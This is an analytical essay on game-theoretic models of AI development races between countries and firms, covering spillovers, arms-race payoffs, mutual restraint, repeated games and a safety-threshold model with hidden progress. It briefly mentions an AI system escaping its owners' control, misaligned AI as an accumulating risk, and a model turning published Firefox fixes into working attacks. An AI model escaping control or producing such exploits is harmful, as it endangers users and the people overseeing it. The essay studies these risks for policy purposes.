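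*Licensing in the Theory of Innovation* (Gallini and Winter, 1985) identifies two gains from a licence: it replaces inferior production methods and avoids wasteful research. The danger is that the follower learns enough from the licensed technology to overtake the leader later, which *A Dynamic Analysis of Licensing* (Choi, 1995) calls the "boomerang" effect. A grant-back clause, which requires the follower to license its improvements back to the leader, reduces this danger.

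The same reasoning could support selling American chips to China, if the sales weakened China's incentive to perfect its own. But a licence removes the buyer's reason to invent only if the buyer expects the licence to last. A government that has seen Washington cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models has a reason to continue its own programme even when the imported product is better and cheaper.

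### How much AI knowledge spills over

It matters whether β is above or below 1/2, but the general evidence is not much help. Two papers, neither about AI, cite the same 1992 survey by the economist Zvi Griliches. Neary and O'Sullivan take a range of 0.2 to 0.4 from it, which would put most industries below the threshold, while Goeree and Hinloopen cite it as evidence that spillovers may be quite large.

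In AI, knowledge spills over through at least three channels. A developer that releases a model's weights gives competitors the finished model, though not necessarily the data and methods behind it. Published methods let others repeat an advance with their own chips. Distillation passes on some of a model's abilities even if the developer keeps the weights secret. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin note in their erratum that generic research usually leaks more than applied development, so a new training method should spread more easily than the engineering needed to run it at scale. Recipients also need some capacity of their own, so a country with few chips and engineers gets less out of a free model than a country that could nearly have built it.

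The best available clue to the total is how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months for 2026, up from its earlier estimate of three. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private-test figures are probably closer to the truth, since developers can tune their models to public tests. These lags also understate how far open models are behind the best closed model. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a capability index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, although the best closed model already scored 60.

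A lag can be converted roughly into a value of β. Suppose an advance is commercially valuable for 12 months and competitors get all of it for free when the lag ends. With a four-month lag, they benefit for eight of the 12 months, so β is about 0.67. With a nine-month lag, it is 0.25. Both values are probably too high, because followers close part of the gap through their own research. The estimates therefore fall on both sides of the threshold, though a value below it is somewhat more likely.

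Spillover is also unlikely to be equal in both directions. Whether a joint plan would raise or lower a country's research depends on the fraction of that research that leaks out. If more than half of the leader's research reaches the follower but less than half of the follower's flows back, the plan would have the leader do more research and the follower less, and few followers would sign it. But a follower that publishes its best models increases the flow back. American developers may well have something to learn from Kimi K3, the open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published.

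Finally, β depends partly on policy. Export controls and a crackdown on distillation would lower it, which would make joint budgets more likely to slow research than to speed it up.

### The advantage of coming second

A country has a second-mover advantage if it does better by letting others pay for a discovery and then copying or buying the result. In D'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, waiting becomes more attractive as spillovers and entry costs rise. In the example with high spillovers (β = 0.8), a follower gets 13.3 if it does no research and 16.2 if it does its share. Some research is worthwhile because the first units are cheap. But if a country must pay a fixed cost before it can do any useful research, as with the computing power for a frontier model, the follower should stay out when that cost is above 2.8. With low spillovers (β = 0.2), it should stay out only when the cost is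 above 5.0.

The economist Luis Garicano and the investor Jesús Saa-Requejo recommend that Europe wait. *The smart second mover* (2025) argues that Europe is unlikely to catch up in building models, partly because its energy costs two to three times as much as America's. But its large market and strong manufacturing and pharmaceutical industries could, they argue, gain a great deal from using AI. They expect several competing suppliers to turn AI into a commodity, so that the profits go to the firms that apply it best. To keep suppliers competing, they want rules that let customers switch easily between models.

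A country saves money by moving second only if it can use what the first mover produces. In *The Smart Second Mover, Part II* (2026), Garicano and Saa-Requejo judge their earlier advice incomplete because they had assumed that companies able to turn general AI into products for hospitals or factories would appear once Europe cleared the obstacles. They now propose that governments create demand through public purchasing and encourage joint ventures between foreign AI companies and European partners.

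Their argument also depends on the forecast that AI will become a commodity. They concede in a footnote that everything changes if a single firm achieves artificial general intelligence and the industry becomes concentrated. Easy switching also doesn't protect a customer if one government controls several of the suppliers and restricts them all at once. Open-weight models that a country has already downloaded offer better protection, though they are some months behind the leading ones.

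### Security, rank and catastrophe

The worst a spillover can do in these models is help a competitor sell more, but in AI it may also help someone carry out an attack. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the AI model GLM 5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. A leader might therefore refuse to share research even when sharing would be commercially profitable, much as the leader in Camacho and colleagues' model withholds technology that could strengthen a rival's army.

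Governments may also care about how well they do relative to a rival. In the example with β = 0.8, joint research raises each country's payoff by 1.2. If a government subtracts half of its rival's payoff from its own, the agreement is worth 0.6 to it. If it subtracts the rival's full payoff, the agreement is worth nothing to it, however much both countries gain.

The models also count faster progress as a benefit and leave out any harm it does to both countries. In the same example, joint research adds 2.74 units of research across the two countries. If each of those units did more than 0.44 of harm to each country, an agreement made on commercial grounds alone would leave both worse off. With β = 0.2, two countries that coordinated their budgets only to save money would cut their research by 40%, which would also reduce the risk of shared harm.

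## Single-decision games between two leading rivals

Two leading rivals may also agree to develop AI more slowly or more safely to reduce harm to both. In the simplest models of mutual restraint, each side chooses once, without knowing what the other will do. In these models, whether an agreement holds depends mostly on how much a country gains by racing while its rival holds back.

### Safety costs speed

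*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical model of how rivalry can make AI less safe. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). A team's speed is its capability minus its safety level, and the fastest team wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

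Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *es* more than losing. But the cut also adds ε/*n* to the chance that the team wins and causes a disaster. The two effects balance at *s* = μ/(*en*). With two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) and μ = 1, each team takes half of the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 50%.

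The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, more rivals and more enmity both raise the risk. Knowing how close rivals are raises it too, because a leader that can see a close competitor has a reason to cut safety. In the right-hand column, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, so a leader that is only just ahead takes almost no precautions. An inspection scheme that revealed how close two countries were could therefore do harm unless it also stopped them from cutting safety.

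Every team in this model tries to build the AI, and when enmity is at its maximum, a disaster is no worse for a team than a rival's victory. A government that feared a disaster more than defeat would have a stronger reason for restraint than the model allows.

### Two countries that can accelerate

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) lets each country either develop AI at a baseline pace or accelerate by putting less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one country wins the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper defines as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks.

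The first country receives *A* and the second receives *B*, which is what it gains from using AGI that the other country built. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*. Any acceleration, by one country or both, costs each of them *c* in shared harm. Country 1's expected payoffs are therefore:

| | Country 2 keeps to baseline | Country 2 accelerates |
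|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 keeps to baseline** | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| **Country 1 accelerates** | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

Suppose *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.3. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50% to 70%. Being first is worth 8 more than being second, so accelerating gains it 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. In general the gain is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), and the type of game depends on whether this gain exceeds *c*.

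With *c* = 1, the gain is larger:

| | Country 2 keeps to baseline | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 keeps to baseline** | 6.0, 6.0 | 3.4, 6.6 |
| **Country 1 accelerates** | 6.6, 3.4 | 5.0, 5.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries accelerate and get 5, although both would get 6 at the baseline pace. With *c* = 3, the harm is larger:

| | Country 2 keeps to baseline | Country 2 accelerates |
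|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 keeps to baseline** | 6.0, 6.0 | 1.4, 4.6 |
| **Country 1 accelerates** | 4.6, 1.4 | 3.0, 3.0 |

Now neither country wants to accelerate if the other holds back, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. Mutual acceleration is also an equilibrium, because if the rival is already accelerating, both countries will suffer the harm *c* anyway, and a country that joins in gains 1.6 without adding to the harm. This makes the game a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. A country should hold back only if it thinks its rival's chance of holding back is above 1.6/*c*, or 53% when *c* = 3. If *c* were 16, the threshold would be 10%.

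Whether restraint can hold depends partly on how much accelerating improves a country's chance of being first. Abraham and colleagues leave this out when they summarise their result as a comparison between the benefits of being first and the risks of acceleration, which makes the summary slightly misleading. In the second table, being first is worth 8 more than being second and the harm is only 3, yet restraint can hold because accelerating improves a country's chance of being first by only 20 percentage points. If accelerating alone raised that chance to 55%, the threshold would fall from 1.6 to 0.4, and even a harm of 1 would produce a stag hunt. Policies that reduce how much speed a country gains by cutting safety may therefore be as useful as policies that reduce the prize for being first.

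The model's least realistic assumption is that a second country's acceleration adds no harm. If the harm is instead 1 when one country accelerates and 3 when both do, a country facing an accelerating rival gets 3.4 by holding back and 3 by accelerating too, so the game is chicken. With harms of 3 and 5, holding back is best whatever the rival does. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that future work could change. It matters a great deal because it determines whether a country should accelerate when its rival does.

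They also treat the two countries as identical. If *c* = 3 and one country values being first at 20 instead of 10, its threshold rises to 3.6 and it accelerates whatever happens. The other country would have preferred mutual restraint but now accelerates as well. They end up with 8 and 3, when restraint would have given them 11 and 6. So one ambitious government is enough to start a race. (In a repeated version of the model, the returns that each country earns before AGI arrives also affect its choice.)

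### A leader that pauses and a follower that races

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let one country be ahead. The prize is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work. Each country can race or pause, and four quantities determine which is better:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead.
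- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − *W*.
- The cost of lost control, *C*, is how bad a disaster is compared with the value of a safe win.
- Uncertainty, σ, is how much luck affects who wins.

If both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−Δ/σ)), where *e* here is the mathematical constant. Racing against a country that pauses changes the odds as much as adding 0.15 to the racing country's capability. It also creates a 15% chance of disaster if the racing country wins, whereas there is no disaster if a country that pauses wins.

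With *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, the paper's equations give the outcomes below. At a gap of 0.2, the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice.

| Outcome | Equal capability | Gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both race ("Preemption") | *C* below 1.6 | *C* below 1.4 |
| Both race or both pause, depending on trust ("Trust") | *C* from 1.6 to 8.9 | never |
| Leader pauses, follower races ("Subversion") | never | *C* from 1.4 to 3.6 |
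| Both pause ("Safe Harmony") | *C* above 8.9 | *C* above 3.6 |

The third row is the most interesting, because a symmetric model cannot produce it. Suppose that *C* = 2 and the gap is 0.2. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Follower pauses | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| **Leader races** | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

The leader is already likely to win, so racing would mostly add danger. The follower has a 12% chance of winning if both pause and 38% if it races while the leader pauses, so it races. The leader still does better by pausing than by racing in return. The overall chance of disaster is about 6%.

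An article in Lawfare argues that the closer a contest for a powerful military technology is, the more sense a truce makes. Armstrong and colleagues' result about close rivals suggests the opposite. In the table, a truce is easier to keep when the countries are equal, because an equal has less need to gamble. A mutual pause can then be stable at a *C* of 1.6, compared with 3.6 when one country is ahead. But a truce between equals may be harder to start, because they need to trust each other over a wide range of *C*, whereas the follower in the right-hand column can count on the leader to pause.

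### The 15% and the perceived cost of disaster

Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of human extinction are around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of comparably severe outcomes. In an earlier survey, the estimated combined chance of bad and extremely bad outcomes was 31%. These figures estimate the danger from advanced AI in general, whereas the figure in the model should be the extra danger from racing instead of pausing. The model also assumes that pausing removes the danger entirely.

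The same 15% determines how much speed a country gains by racing. If the figure were 5%, racing would be safer but bring less speed, and equal rivals could sustain a pause only if *C* were above 2.9. If the risk were 5% but racing kept its original speed advantage, *C* would have to be above 6.8. There is no obvious reason for the two quantities to be equal, so a separate estimate of the speed gained would be very useful.

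Two of the model's labels can also mislead. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations somebody always builds it, and raising σ only brings the rivals' chances of winning closer to even. This halves the threshold for equal rivals, from 1.6 to 0.8, because racing then does less to improve a country's chances. A "moratorium" in the model is a slower, perfectly safe race, which the leader usually wins. In the example, a mutual pause is worth 0.88 to the leader and 0.12 to the follower. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and the follower in this model would have the same objection.

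They argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see loss of control as a serious threat. More than 30,000 people signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, 61% of Americans told pollsters that AI poses risks to humanity, and 28 countries signed a declaration on the dangers at a summit in Britain. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reports that fear of catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' next meeting. This is better evidence than a poll because the presidents would make the decision.

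But *C* measures the harm relative to the value of winning. A government that comes to fear disaster twice as much and to value winning twice as much has the same *C* as before. The title of the American government's 2025 AI plan includes the words "Winning the Race", so the value it puts on winning may well have risen too. When the leader pauses and the follower races, the follower's view is the one that matters, and polls of Americans provide little evidence of it.

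### How benefits, shares and harms produce each game

One can calculate the payoffs from the chances of good and bad outcomes instead of assuming their order. Suppose two countries agree to develop advanced AI only through a joint programme. The programme has a 90% chance of producing beneficial AI worth 10, which they split equally, and a 10% chance of producing harmful AI, which lowers each country's payoff by *H*. A country that breaks the agreement also runs a secret project, which has a 60% chance of giving it another 10 and a 40% chance of lowering each country's payoff by *H*. If both break the agreement, there are two national projects and no joint programme.

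All these numbers are assumptions. Changing *H* alone produces four of the five standard games:

| Harm *H* | Both keep the agreement | Breaks it alone | Keeps it alone | Both break it | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 5.2 | Deadlock |
| 4 | 4.1 | 8.5 | 2.5 | 2.8 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10 | 3.5 | 5.5 | −0.5 | −2.0 | Chicken |
| 20 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −5.5 | −10.0 | Harmony |

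The split of the benefits also matters. With *H* = 4 and a 70:30 split, the country with the larger share is in a game of chicken and would keep the agreement even if the other broke it, while the country with the smaller share is in deadlock and prefers no agreement.

In the bottom row, cooperation is dominant, so neither country needs to trust the other. Each does best when both cooperate, as in a stag hunt, but here a country that expects its rival to cheat also loses less by keeping the agreement (5.5) than by breaking it (10). Diplomats would therefore do better to convince both governments that the harm really is that large than to build trust between them.

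This set-up cannot produce a stag hunt as long as the joint programme is worth having. A country should not start a secret project that does it more harm than good, whether or not its rival starts one. A stag hunt requires an additional penalty for being the only one to hold back, such as domination by the rival. In the bottom row, the penalty would have to exceed 4.5. Abraham and colleagues' model has a penalty of this kind, because a country that is cautious when its rival is not is less likely to be first.

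### The case for racing

The case for racing rests on this fear of domination. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival would be at stake. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* rejects this argument and sums up its popular form: if we do not build it, they will, and that would be worse.

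*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also rejects racing but sets out the case for it carefully. That case has four premises: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, that a country's security depends on who that is, and that some rival is racing or soon will be. Supporters add that AGI could cure diseases and raise incomes, so delay would postpone these benefits. They also argue that slowing down would not help safety much, because researchers need advanced models to study and may need to use them to make later models safe. Finally, if AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could quickly become decisive.

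A supporter of racing can accept that AI is extremely dangerous. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing but gives an example of this reasoning. The United States is about to build superintelligence and believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese domination. If the American government considers these outcomes equally bad and cares only about national survival, it will build superintelligence because that carries the lower risk.

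There is some evidence for the fourth premise. In September 2025 the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. The following month the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a ban on superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, responded by citing Alibaba's plan to argue that stopping alone would give China an enormous advantage.

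### Replies to the case for racing

Katzke and Futerman reply that a technology able to dominate the world would also endanger the country that raced to build it. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent would have a reason to attack data centres or chip factories first. A system powerful enough to defeat a superpower could also destroy its owner if it escaped control. The few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's courts and legislature. These dangers add to the 10% in their example. If they brought the total to 25%, the United States should hold back even though it still feared China.

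A second reply is that the prize is smaller than supporters think. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would give a country neither a reliable first strike on a well-prepared nuclear power nor a perfect defence against it, so even a country far ahead in AI could not safely invade such a rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a decisive advantage may require a very large lead, which rivals could reduce by stealing models or sabotaging data centres.

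These two replies partly conflict. If nuclear deterrence survives, losing the race is less bad, but rivals also have less reason to attack the leader. Someone who accepts Fearon's argument should therefore give less weight to Katzke and Futerman's warning about war. The warning still deserves some weight because, as Karl Mueller points out in the same collection, governments act on what they believe. A government that wrongly feared losing its deterrent could still start a war.

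Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that if racing doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long to study models at each level of capability. Tests for dangerous behaviour also help only if a developer can stop when a model fails them. This is a strong answer to the claim that slowing down brings little safety, though it doesn't settle how much better models might speed up safety work. The laws, treaties and public debate that some of the risks require would be harder to speed up in this way.

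In the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Sarah Kreps makes a different argument for speed. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which governments cannot tell how close their rivals are to AGI, and that a faster, more transparent race could shorten it. Miles Brundage replies that competition already leads companies to cut corners and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves. In Abraham and colleagues' model, Kreps's argument would imply a smaller *c* and Brundage's a larger one. Kreps's argument depends on transparency, but a race gives each side a reason for secrecy.

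Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum judged in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, since governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems and many leading models were openly available. They warned that a country that raced could cause the race it feared. But they take no position on whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will do so regardless. This is a large concession, because it makes the argument depend on what each country expects the other to do.

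### Which game is it?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present their argument as a series of changes to a payoff table. They intend only the ranking of the payoffs to matter.

| Step in the argument | Both hold back | Races alone | Both race | Holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Add the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Add doubts about a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
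| Add the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The second row is still a prisoner's dilemma, so the danger of a race does not by itself make restraint stable. In the third row, racing is never worse than holding back and is sometimes better. Only the last step produces a stag hunt, and it does so only if mutual restraint is worth more than winning alone. Someone who thinks victory would bring lasting security will reject that step. The third step also lowers the winner's payoff without raising the loser's. If victory does not bring domination, holding back alone should be worth more than 0, and if it were worth more than 1, the final game would be harmony.

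Katzke and Futerman also conclude that the game is a stag hunt, or trust dilemma. In their printed table, however, a country that cooperates alone gets 2 and one that defects alone gets 0, so cooperating is better whatever the rival does. They probably swapped the two numbers. With the numbers reversed, each country gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 2. A country should then cooperate if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do so, which fits their claim that inspections need not be perfect.

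That low figure comes from the assumption that holding back alone is only slightly worse than a mutual race. If being at a rival's mercy were worth −40 instead of 0, the required chance would be 84%. In their example of the United States and China, the American government would have to be 90% sure that China would not build superintelligence, assuming that the United States comes first if it builds. In the last row of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's table, the required chance is one in three. All these games except the American-Chinese example are plainly stag hunts, but they would justify very different policies.

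Babic and Wong also use the stag hunt label, but with less support. They compare the race they reject to two drivers heading for a cliff, which is a game of chicken. A driver in that game should swerve if the other will not, whereas supporters of racing believe a country should race if its rival does. Babic and Wong's "stag", the reward for cooperating, also combines gains from trade with the avoidance of dangerous mistakes. Countries can trade without slowing down, so the gains from trade do not show that mutual restraint would be stable.

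Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, considers restraint rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. That condition is essential in a stag hunt, and Martin and Kelly's conclusion would hold without it only in a harmony game. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that independent auditors could check limits on frontier development. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, are more doubtful, because military and civilian AI are often identical and inspectors would have to see military and economic secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence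 project to be easier to distinguish from other AI projects, since with current methods it would need enormous data centres.

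## Races that unfold over time

In the games described so far, each country chooses its pace once. AI development takes years, so countries can react to each other, earn money from each generation of models and hide what they are working on. Being able to react can make restraint easier to sustain, but secrecy usually makes it harder.

### Earning along the way

Abraham and colleagues extend their one-shot game to an open-ended series of rounds. With probability *p*, a round passes without AGI, each country collects an interim return from ordinary AI, and the race continues. Otherwise, AGI arrives, the countries get the payoffs of the one-shot game, and the race ends.

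The interim return is *C* for each country if both keep to the baseline pace and *D* for each if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets *F* and the cautious country gets *E*. In the simplest version, each country picks one pace and keeps it until AGI arrives. Mutual caution is then stable if

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*

The second bracket on the left is what a country gains in the final prize by accelerating alone, minus the shared harm. The fraction spreads that gain over the average number of rounds before AGI, *p*/(1 − *p*). The right-hand side is how much more a country gains from each round of joint caution than from a round of accelerating alone.

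With the earlier values of *A* = 10, *B* = 2, *x* = 0.3 and *c* = 1, accelerating alone gains 0.6.

| Chance *p* that AGI does not arrive in a round | Average number of interim rounds | *C* must exceed *F* by more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 |

So a prisoner's dilemma can turn into a game where restraint holds, provided that a cautious country earns slightly more before AGI arrives and AGI is far off. But it is not obvious why a cautious country would earn more, since one that accelerates should usually have better products to sell, which would make *F* larger than *C*.

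Abraham and colleagues list a high *p* among the conditions that help cooperation, but it helps only if *C* is larger than *F*. Suppose instead that *c* = 3, so that the one-shot game is a stag hunt, and that accelerating alone earns 0.5 more per round than joint caution. At *p* = 0.5, caution can survive a difference of up to 1.4, so it is stable. At *p* = 0.9, the limit is 0.16, so caution fails, because a longer wait for AGI gives a country more rounds in which to profit from racing.

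### Threatening to race

Countries can also make their pace depend on what the other has done. If they know which round is the last, this doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both defect there, which leaves nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the start. If the end is uncertain, a threat can work. Abraham and colleagues consider a "grim trigger", where both countries keep to the baseline until one accelerates and then both accelerate for good. Caution holds if

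*c* + (*p*/(1 − *p*))(*C* − *D*) > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + *p*(*F* − *D*)

Suppose that *c* = 1, the other numbers are the original ones, and joint caution and joint acceleration earn the same interim return. At *p* = 0.9, restraint is now stable even if accelerating alone earns up to 0.93 more per round. At *p* = 0.5, the limit is 0.4. The threat helps because a defector has better odds of being first for only one round. After that, its rival accelerates too, and both face the harm *c* when AGI arrives.

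A country can respond only to a defection that it notices. If all the interim returns are equal, the threat of punishment still works at *p* = 0.9 as long as the rival notices within nine rounds. At *p* = 0.5, it works only if the rival notices after a single round, because otherwise AGI is too likely to arrive before the punishment does. Countries that expect AGI sooner therefore need faster monitoring.

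The threat must also be believable, and in this model it is because a second country's acceleration is assumed to add no harm. Without that assumption, the injured country might prefer to stay cautious, and its rival could race without fear of punishment. The model also keeps *p* the same whatever the countries do, so acceleration changes who builds AGI but not when. If acceleration brought AGI closer, countries would have less time to detect and punish a rival's acceleration.

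Repetition looks less helpful in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper. Root starts with a one-shot game in which the United States and China both choose sabotage, even though mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Repeated play, "wonder weapons" that follow from AGI breakthroughs and the possibility of a preemptive strike each make the competition worse. Cooperation on nonproliferation becomes possible when Root adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and misaligned AI. Shared harm is also important in Abraham and colleagues' condition, where the threat fails if *c* is zero and joint caution earns no more than joint racing.

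### A race against a safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has a more detailed model, in which two profit-maximising firms developing AI can change speed at any moment. Fudenberg and Koh suggest only in a footnote that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

- Each firm's capability grows at a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Development itself costs nothing.
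- A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1. It stands for the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, and the firms cannot influence it.
- There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it there is a risk, which may grow with the distance. The risk continues during a pause until safety catches up.
- A firm's profit is *e*^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability), where α is larger than β. Its own progress therefore raises its profit, its rival's progress lowers it, and equal progress by both raises both firms' profits.

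A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. They can avoid all risk by "pacing", which means advancing together along the threshold at speed *g*.

Suppose the risk above the threshold is a constant λ per year, α − β = 0.1, *g* = 0.5, and the firms discount future profits at *r* = 0.15 a year. They start level at the threshold, each earning a profit of 1 a year. Joint pacing is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) = 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10 to each. Joint racing makes profits grow twice as fast but exposes the firms to the risk, so it is worth 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ) = 1/(0.05 + λ) to each. The two values are equal when λ = 0.05, roughly a 5% chance of disaster a year.

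Each firm controls only its own speed, so this comparison is not yet an equilibrium condition. A firm's gain from changing only its own speed depends on the separate values of α and β, not just their difference. Suppose α = 0.3 and β = 0.2.

For pacing, this test happens to give the same cutoff of 0.05. A firm that races from a tie earns at least as much as it would under joint racing, because its rival can at best keep up and the risk depends only on the leading firm. Each firm would therefore abandon pacing below 0.05. Above 0.05, a firm that breaks away and immediately triggers a race earns less than it did by pacing.

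The cutoff for racing is higher. Suppose a firm has reached the threshold and is 0.1 ahead of a rival that always races. If the firm waits there for the rival to catch up, it waits 0.2 years and ends up with 0.1 less capability than if it had raced. That lowers its later profits by about 3%, but it also avoids 0.2 years of risk, which is worth about 3% when λ = 0.15. The leader would rather wait if λ is above 0.15 but prefers to race if λ is below it, so racing whatever happens is an equilibrium below 0.15.

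| Risk λ | Value of joint racing | Value of joint pacing | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 14.3 | 10 | only racing |
| 0.05 | 10.0 | 10 | racing or pacing |
| 0.10 | 6.7 | 10 | racing or pacing |
| 0.20 | 4.0 | 10 | only pacing |

These are equilibria where each firm bases its choices only on the current capabilities and safety threshold, not on how they came about. In general, the cutoffs are (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α. If the risk varies with the distance above the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective" risk, the constant risk that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the varying risk.

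The middle region is similar to a stag hunt. Both firms would rather pace, but neither can get there by slowing down alone. The region's width is (1 − *g*)β, so it grows with the damage that each firm's progress does to the other. Intense competition can therefore trap firms in a race that both would like to leave, even at levels of risk where less competitive firms would have no reason to race.

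Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs because pacing firms give up less growth. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs would fall to 0.02 and 0.06. This is a good argument for funding safety research, but such research may not be enough to prevent racing. If risk starts at zero and rises steadily with distance above the threshold, a racing equilibrium can survive however close *g* is to 1.

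The assumption that safety advances at a fixed speed favours pacing. If safety research needs advanced models, as supporters of racing argue, slowing capability would also slow progress on safety. The assumption that firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits works against pacing. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms also counted the losses to society. A government would presumably count at least the losses of its own citizens.

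### Progress that rivals cannot see

In the basic model, each firm sees the other's capability immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then let firms keep new models internal for a fixed time *L* before deploying them. Profit and risk depend only on deployed models, and a firm learns about its rival's progress only when the rival deploys. A firm can therefore race secretly for a time *L* before its rival can respond. By then it is ahead by *L*(1 − *g*), and it keeps this lead even if the rival races for the rest of the game.

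Their formula gives the longest lag at which pacing survives. In the example above, pacing cannot survive any lag if the risk is 0.05. The limit is about one year at a risk of 0.06 and almost six years at 0.10, and there is no limit at 0.15 or above.

A lag of six months would therefore matter only if the risk were between 0.05 and about 0.055. This result, which makes secrecy look like a minor problem, depends heavily on how fierce the competition is. If α and β were 0.6 and 0.5, which keeps the difference between them the same, the longest safe lag at a risk of 0.06 would fall from a year to less than five months. Governments may also be able to hide progress for much longer than companies, since a company has to release a model to earn money from it and a military does not.

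Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as the research group METR track it from inside the company. The evaluator would only have to report early enough that the rival's threat to race could still act as a deterrent. It would not have to slow anyone down itself. Inspecting a secret government project would be harder, for the reasons Vaynman and Volpe give.

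### Stopping when the other side may not

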